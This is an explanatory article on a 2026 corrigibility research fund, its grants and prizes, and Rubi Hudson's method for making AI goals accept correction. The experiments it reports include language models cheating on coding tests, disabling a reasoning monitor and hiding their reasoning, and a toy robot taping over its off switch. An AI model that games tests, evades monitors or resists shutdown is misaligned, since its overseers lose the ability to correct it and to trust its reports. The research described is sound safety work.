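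Company money can also steer research done elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, announced in 2026 with Google DeepMind as a partner, credits three papers as its inspiration. One came from Google DeepMind, and the other two came from a British government agency and the foundation itself. Risks from large groups of interacting agents are a reasonable subject, but the $10 million also gives academics who need grants a reason to choose it.

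OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is a better funding model. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence which projects are selected, and that companies have no special advantage in many useful kinds of research. It wants independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, partly in case today's main methods stop working. Formal corrigibility theory fits that description well. Max Harms makes a similar distinction in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, where he is reluctant to spend scarce grant money on work that Anthropic would eagerly hire somebody to do.

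## The Corrigibility Research Fund of 2026

MIRI had mostly turned to other work by the time anyone set up a fund for corrigibility alone. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

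Max Harms kept working on corrigibility at MIRI. He agrees with his colleagues that the companies should stop, but he researches what they should aim for if they don't.

### Corrigibility as an AI's only goal

Harms set out "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST, in a series of online essays in 2024. In the 2014 report and most of the work that followed, researchers gave an agent a job and then looked for a way to make it also accept correction. Harms thinks the job itself causes the problem, because it conflicts with any safeguard the designers add. Under CAST, an agent looks for a cancer cure only because its principals have asked for one, so it has no goal of its own to protect.

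The goal is much broader than accepting shutdown. Harms compares a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss and passes on facts the boss may have missed. On the podcast Doom Debates, he said such an AI would save its principal from an oncoming car, because a dead principal can't correct anything. It wouldn't lock the principal in a tower for safety, because the principal would object.

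AI companies often train models to be both helpful and harmless, and Harms gave an example in which the two conflict. A user asks for help setting up a biology lab, supposedly to design a vaccine against an engineered virus. The model can't tell whether the user is lying, so it refuses. A CAST model would recognise that the user isn't its principal and ask the company's staff what to do. This is sensible for rare and dangerous requests, but staff could hardly answer every awkward question from millions of users.

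Harms believes that obedience, honesty and caution all follow from one fairly simple idea, which would make corrigibility easier to teach than human values. He tried to write the idea as an equation, roughly the principal's power multiplied by how little the AI disturbs the world, but he thinks the equation is still wrong, though close. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, a sympathetic review of his essays, raises the concern that people who try to describe corrigibility come up with different concepts, many of which look unworkable. Harms shares this concern and suggested asking many people, or AI systems, what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations and checking whether the answers agree.

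Training rarely produces exactly the goal that designers want, so it matters whether a near miss can be corrected. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Harms said that an AI with only a rough version of corrigibility might still search itself for flaws and report them. Its developers could then correct it and bring it closer to full corrigibility, provided it didn't become much more capable in the meantime. But he also said that an AI that is 99% corrigible and 1% interested in paperclips might escape to pursue paperclips. When Wiblin asked how anyone would know which part would determine its behaviour, Harms answered that you don't, and called the whole project extremely dangerous.

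Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, debated him on Doom Debates. Gillen agreed that corrigibility is a good target because it lets people make a mistake and survive it. But he thinks that looking for ways an agent isn't corrigible, and patching them as they turn up, is poor engineering for this problem. He thinks people would need a much deeper understanding of AI before they could build corrigibility in.

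Harms conceded much of this. He agreed that persuading Anthropic to make Claude corrigible wouldn't be enough to change the outcome, because so many other things could go wrong, but he thought it might leave five problems to solve instead of six. This is a better argument for aiming at corrigibility than for patching flaws as people find them. Patches help if the flaws people find are similar to the ones they miss, and nobody has shown that this is true of an AI trained to be corrigible.

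Experiments could at least show how current models respond to such training. Potham and Harms had proposed CAST for foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, in June 2025. But according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the October interview, Harms said essentially no experimental work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs, or papers testing the idea in practice.

### The donor, the host and the rules

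At LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and their readers, Harms talked about this neglect in 2026 with Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment research. McCluskey then provided the money for a fund. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the LessWrong forum, agreed to host it and appointed Harms, who had never been a grantmaker, to manage it. Lightcone formally has the final say, but in practice Harms decides alone.

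He promised at least $200,000 in 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. He expected most grants to be between $5,000 and $35,000, enough to pay for a short project or the computing for a medium-sized training run. A researcher could start with a grant and later win prizes if the work proved good, and the same work could win more than one prize.

Harms wants to influence the AI systems that companies will build, so he is unlikely to fund theory that would seem too esoteric to somebody like Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic, or designs that don't fit current machine learning practice. Koen Holtman's agents would probably fail that test. Harms also rules out work that notably speeds up AI capabilities, and he can't pay for tuition, political lobbying or a for-profit company. He welcomes negative results, rival definitions of corrigibility and arguments that it is a bad idea.

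Within those limits, Harms cares more about people than projects. If $25,000 persuades somebody to work on alignment instead of making AI more powerful, he thinks the career change matters far more than what the money pays for. His ideal applicant is an outsider who was interested in corrigibility before the fund existed. Asking for little money helps. Obviously AI-written applications count against applicants, and he regrets that this may cause him to miss some brilliant people who don't know the field or don't write fluent English.

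### The first round of grants

By the deadline of 23 August, more than 100 people and organisations had applied for a total of about $2.5 million. Harms could spend between $50,000 and $150,000. He made eight grants totalling $132,000, about 5% of what applicants had asked for.

| Project | Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark for corrigibility, and training open models on CAST | Ian Kahn | $35,000 |
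| How language models represent corrigibility internally | Jared Glover | $20,000 |
| A separate channel for a model to flag its own misbehaviour | Florian Dietz | $20,000 |
| A formal definition, with computer-checked proofs | Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | $20,000 |
| Principled Agents, a new research group | Rubi Hudson | $20,000 |
| Games about how an AI responds to correction | Alfaxad Eyembe | $12,500 |
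| Training a language model to be corrigible | Ben Saudek | $3,000 |
| A pilot study of AI overriding people for their own good | Nick R. | $1,500 |

Several recipients are newcomers, as Harms had hoped. Glover founded a robotics company, Saudek is an undergraduate and Nick R. is a physician with experience in palliative care. Harms acknowledged that there was a good chance many grantees won't produce much of importance, and a risk that the most promising will leave for Anthropic. He also worried that a company might use a benchmark like Kahn's to make its models look corrigible when they aren't.

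Only one grant went mainly to formal theory. Harms considers mathematics very useful for testing intuitions about corrigibility, but almost nobody proposed mathematical work, philosophical work, or research on how corrigibility training might affect AI systems, whose welfare may matter. Harms turned down one proposal he had liked, a survey of ordinary people's intuitions about corrigibility, which sounds similar to the test he had suggested on Doom Debates.

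### A second opinion from Claude

Harms first read every application himself and rated about 75% as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising. He then gave 93 of them to Claude, one at a time, along with a draft of his selection criteria. Claude researched each applicant, looked for warning signs and gave its own rating. Harms spent about 13 hours on this part, though he did other things while Claude was working.

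Harms and Claude gave the same rating 73% of the time, though Harms pointed out that a reader who rejected everyone would have agreed with him slightly more often. In about 13% of cases, Harms adopted Claude's view after looking again, usually by dropping somebody he had liked. In another 4% or so, Claude changed its rating after he added to its instructions, and he overruled it in three further cases.

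Claude's second opinion was not entirely independent, because it worked from Harms's own criteria and could sometimes see his replies to applicants. It also gave applicants credit when their software passed as many tests as they claimed, though Harms wasn't worried about them lying about test results. In two cases it kept recommending academics whose applications he thought an AI had written and whose references to his work he found superficial. It helped mainly by making him slow down and reconsider. He held video calls with the few finalists he was least sure of.

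### Prizes for finished work

Harms gave $27,000 in prizes to six researchers in July, mostly to learn how the process worked. In September he gave another $48,000, more than the $40,000 scheduled in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*. The two rounds rewarded about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. Harms passed over the four researchers who wrote the 2014 report, along with Paul Christiano and other established figures, because he had little money and wanted it to go to people who were still building their reputations.

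Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto won the largest prize, $14,000, for *Corrigibility Transformation*. Harms called the paper perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though he didn't think the year had produced any huge leap in understanding corrigibility. *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, also won a prize. It gives AI agents ordinary computer work in which they have to choose between finishing a task and remaining open to correction. The award suggests that Harms will reward a careful test of current models, despite his doubts about much of the research on them.

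The first grants and the prizes total $207,000, already more than the promised minimum. That is about a third of an average award from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Applications for a second round of grants closed on 31 October, but Harms does not appear to have announced the results by early December. He planned to award at least $60,000 more in prizes in mid-December.

### How Hudson's transformation works

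Hudson's method converts almost any goal into a version that accepts updates. An update can be a new goal or an order to shut down, provided it arrives through a channel the agent's principals have designated. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if an agent pursuing it would choose the same actions even if those updates could never take effect. Such an agent has no reason to prevent them.

The coffee robot example illustrates the steps. As before, the robot earns 10 points for a delivery, the chance of a press is one in ten, and the robot loses half a point if it uses the tape.

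1. **Score each action immediately.** The robot gets a single score for each action, equal to what it could expect to earn in total under its old goal. It no longer has to keep running to collect its points. But it still uses the tape, because that scores 9.5 and leaving the switch alone scores 9.
2. **Let the robot refuse to stop.** Refusing is free, so the tape is now a waste of half a point. The robot leaves the switch alone and ignores anybody who presses it, for a score of 10.
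3. **Score every action as if the robot were going to refuse.** Leaving the switch alone now scores 10 whether or not the robot would obey, so it has no reason to refuse.
4. **Add a small bonus for accepting.** A bonus of 0.1 is enough to settle the matter.

| What the robot does | Score after step 2 | Score after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the switch alone and accepts a stop order | 9 | 10.1 |
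| Tapes over the switch and would refuse to stop | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Tapes over the switch and would accept a stop order | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The robot goes straight for the coffee and stops if somebody tells it to. The bonus gives it no reason to press its own switch, because it gets the same 0.1 for being willing to stop whether or not an order comes. It also receives its score after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with the reward would come too late to help.

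Hudson proved that an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original goal until the first update request, and that no other corrigible goal scores better when measured by the original one. The proofs rest on several assumptions. The original goal can't include its own survival. An action must have the same effects whichever goal the agent has. This fails if people treat corrigible agents differently, though Hudson expects that they would mostly treat them better. Blocking an update must also have at least a small downside for the agent, since the method gives it no reason to avoid blocking one when there is no downside.

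The method resembles Holtman's, in which the robot plans in an imaginary world where its switch does nothing. But Hudson's method is easier to combine with current AI, because the agent needs only a prediction of how well each action would turn out if it refused updates, and engineers already train neural networks to make similar predictions. A network could still learn something other than the goal it is trained on. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a less formal post by Hudson, argues that the rewards would consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour even in a model that doesn't really pursue goals.

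The robot still won't maintain its own off switch, as with an agent that has utility indifference. If the switch is broken and repairing it loses the robot 1 point, the repair scores 9.1 and leaving it broken scores 10.1. Hudson's extension for agents that build other agents penalises building any that aren't corrigible, but someone has to supply a list of the actions that would create such agents.

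### What the experiments found

*Corrigibility Transformation* includes two gridworld experiments. In the first, the agent can disable two shutdown signals on the way to its goal, one from a designated channel and one from elsewhere. It should disable only the one from elsewhere. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually did this. Agents with ordinary training almost never did, and neither did agents given extra reward for updates or forced to accept them.

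In the second, an agent earned points for picking any fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update telling it to pick only ripe fruit. Hudson's method came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given a large reward for updates did almost as well overall, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit so that they could be updated.

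Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat. In one version they were told nothing about disabling the monitor, and in another they were told that they could disable it. In a third, Hudson gave them the transformed goal in their instructions.

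| | No option to disable the monitor | Could disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to hide their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to escape the monitor, but the models kept cheating. This is expected, because the method leaves the original goal unchanged, and here that goal was to pass the tests. Hudson only told the models their goal, so the results don't show that training would instil the same behaviour. Hudson suggests trying the method in training next.

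A Coefficient Giving grant funded the research for *Corrigibility Transformation*, and Hudson did much of it while visiting Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, included the paper in its 2026 programme. Harms's prize came after these institutions had supported the paper, and his separate $20,000 grant pays for further work by Hudson's group, Principled Agents. The group is studying how to get an AI to predict only the outcomes that matter to a decision, which could help people see why it chose an action. It then plans to look for ways to make agents prefer actions that people can reverse.

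Harms disagrees with Hudson on several points, and the two have been debating them online. Hudson's method can make a paperclip maximiser accept correction, but the AI remains a paperclip maximiser until somebody corrects it. Harms would rather not give the AI such a goal in the first place.

### Would corrigible AI concentrate power?

A reader of the fund's announcement argued that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good. A fully corrigible superintelligence would serve whoever controls it, and the reader saw no reliable way to control those people. The reader argued that elections work too slowly to stop a few executives who could suddenly order an automated army to seize power. The reader thought that solving corrigibility would make good futures modestly more likely and suffering on an astronomical scale much more likely.

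Harms replied that he would consider a strong argument of this kind for a prize. He agreed that concentrated power is dangerous, but said that most people aren't sadists and that he would rather live under an AI company's chief executive than have an unfriendly AI wipe everyone out. He also thought familiar checks could help, such as requiring commands to be in writing and delaying them 24 hours so a governing body could review them.

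In his hypothetical example, an international consortium puts 14 people in charge of an AI. All 14 have to agree before the AI accepts a correction, but any one of them can shut it down. They soon deadlock on nearly everything except projects that everybody wants, such as curing cancer.

Such a committee would be hard for one person to abuse. But the reader had asked for a plan that governments and companies are likely to adopt before superintelligence arrives, and Harms's story begins with an American president and China agreeing to slow down. He admitted the story had gaps. His better argument was that if researchers wait until misuse is no longer a danger, they may have no alignment method ready when a crisis produces better government.

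Hudson's paper also warns that people could use corrigibility to redirect an AI from the public good to private interests. It calls for care over who may send updates and which updates they may send. None of the eight grants is mainly about this problem. Nick R.'s pilot study, which received only $1,500, comes closest because it examines when an AI might be justified in overriding a person.

### One donor and one judge

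Harms, who developed CAST, also decides who gets the money. Three of the eight grants, worth $58,000 or 44% of the total, went to projects that explicitly build on CAST. Kahn was already one of his main partners in discussing CAST, and Saudek had spent the summer writing about corrigibility with his encouragement. This is partly to be expected in such a small field, since Harms was looking for people who had been interested before there was any money, and many of them would naturally have contacted him.

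He has tried to limit the problem by funding Hudson despite their disagreements, setting aside prize money for one of his critics, and publishing his criteria and his reasons for each grant so outsiders can judge his choices. But publishing his views also makes it easier for applicants to tell him what he wants to hear, which is why he distrusts superficial praise for CAST. And no one else had to agree with his selections, whereas the 2022 to 2023 contest had three judges in its final round.

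For the second round, Harms moved applications to Lightcone Commons, a website where other grantmakers can read them too. Applicants he rejects can now find another funder more easily, so his blind spots matter less. Finding another donor like McCluskey would be harder. McCluskey has indicated that more money could follow if there are good opportunities, but Harms still describes future prizes as dependent on continued support.
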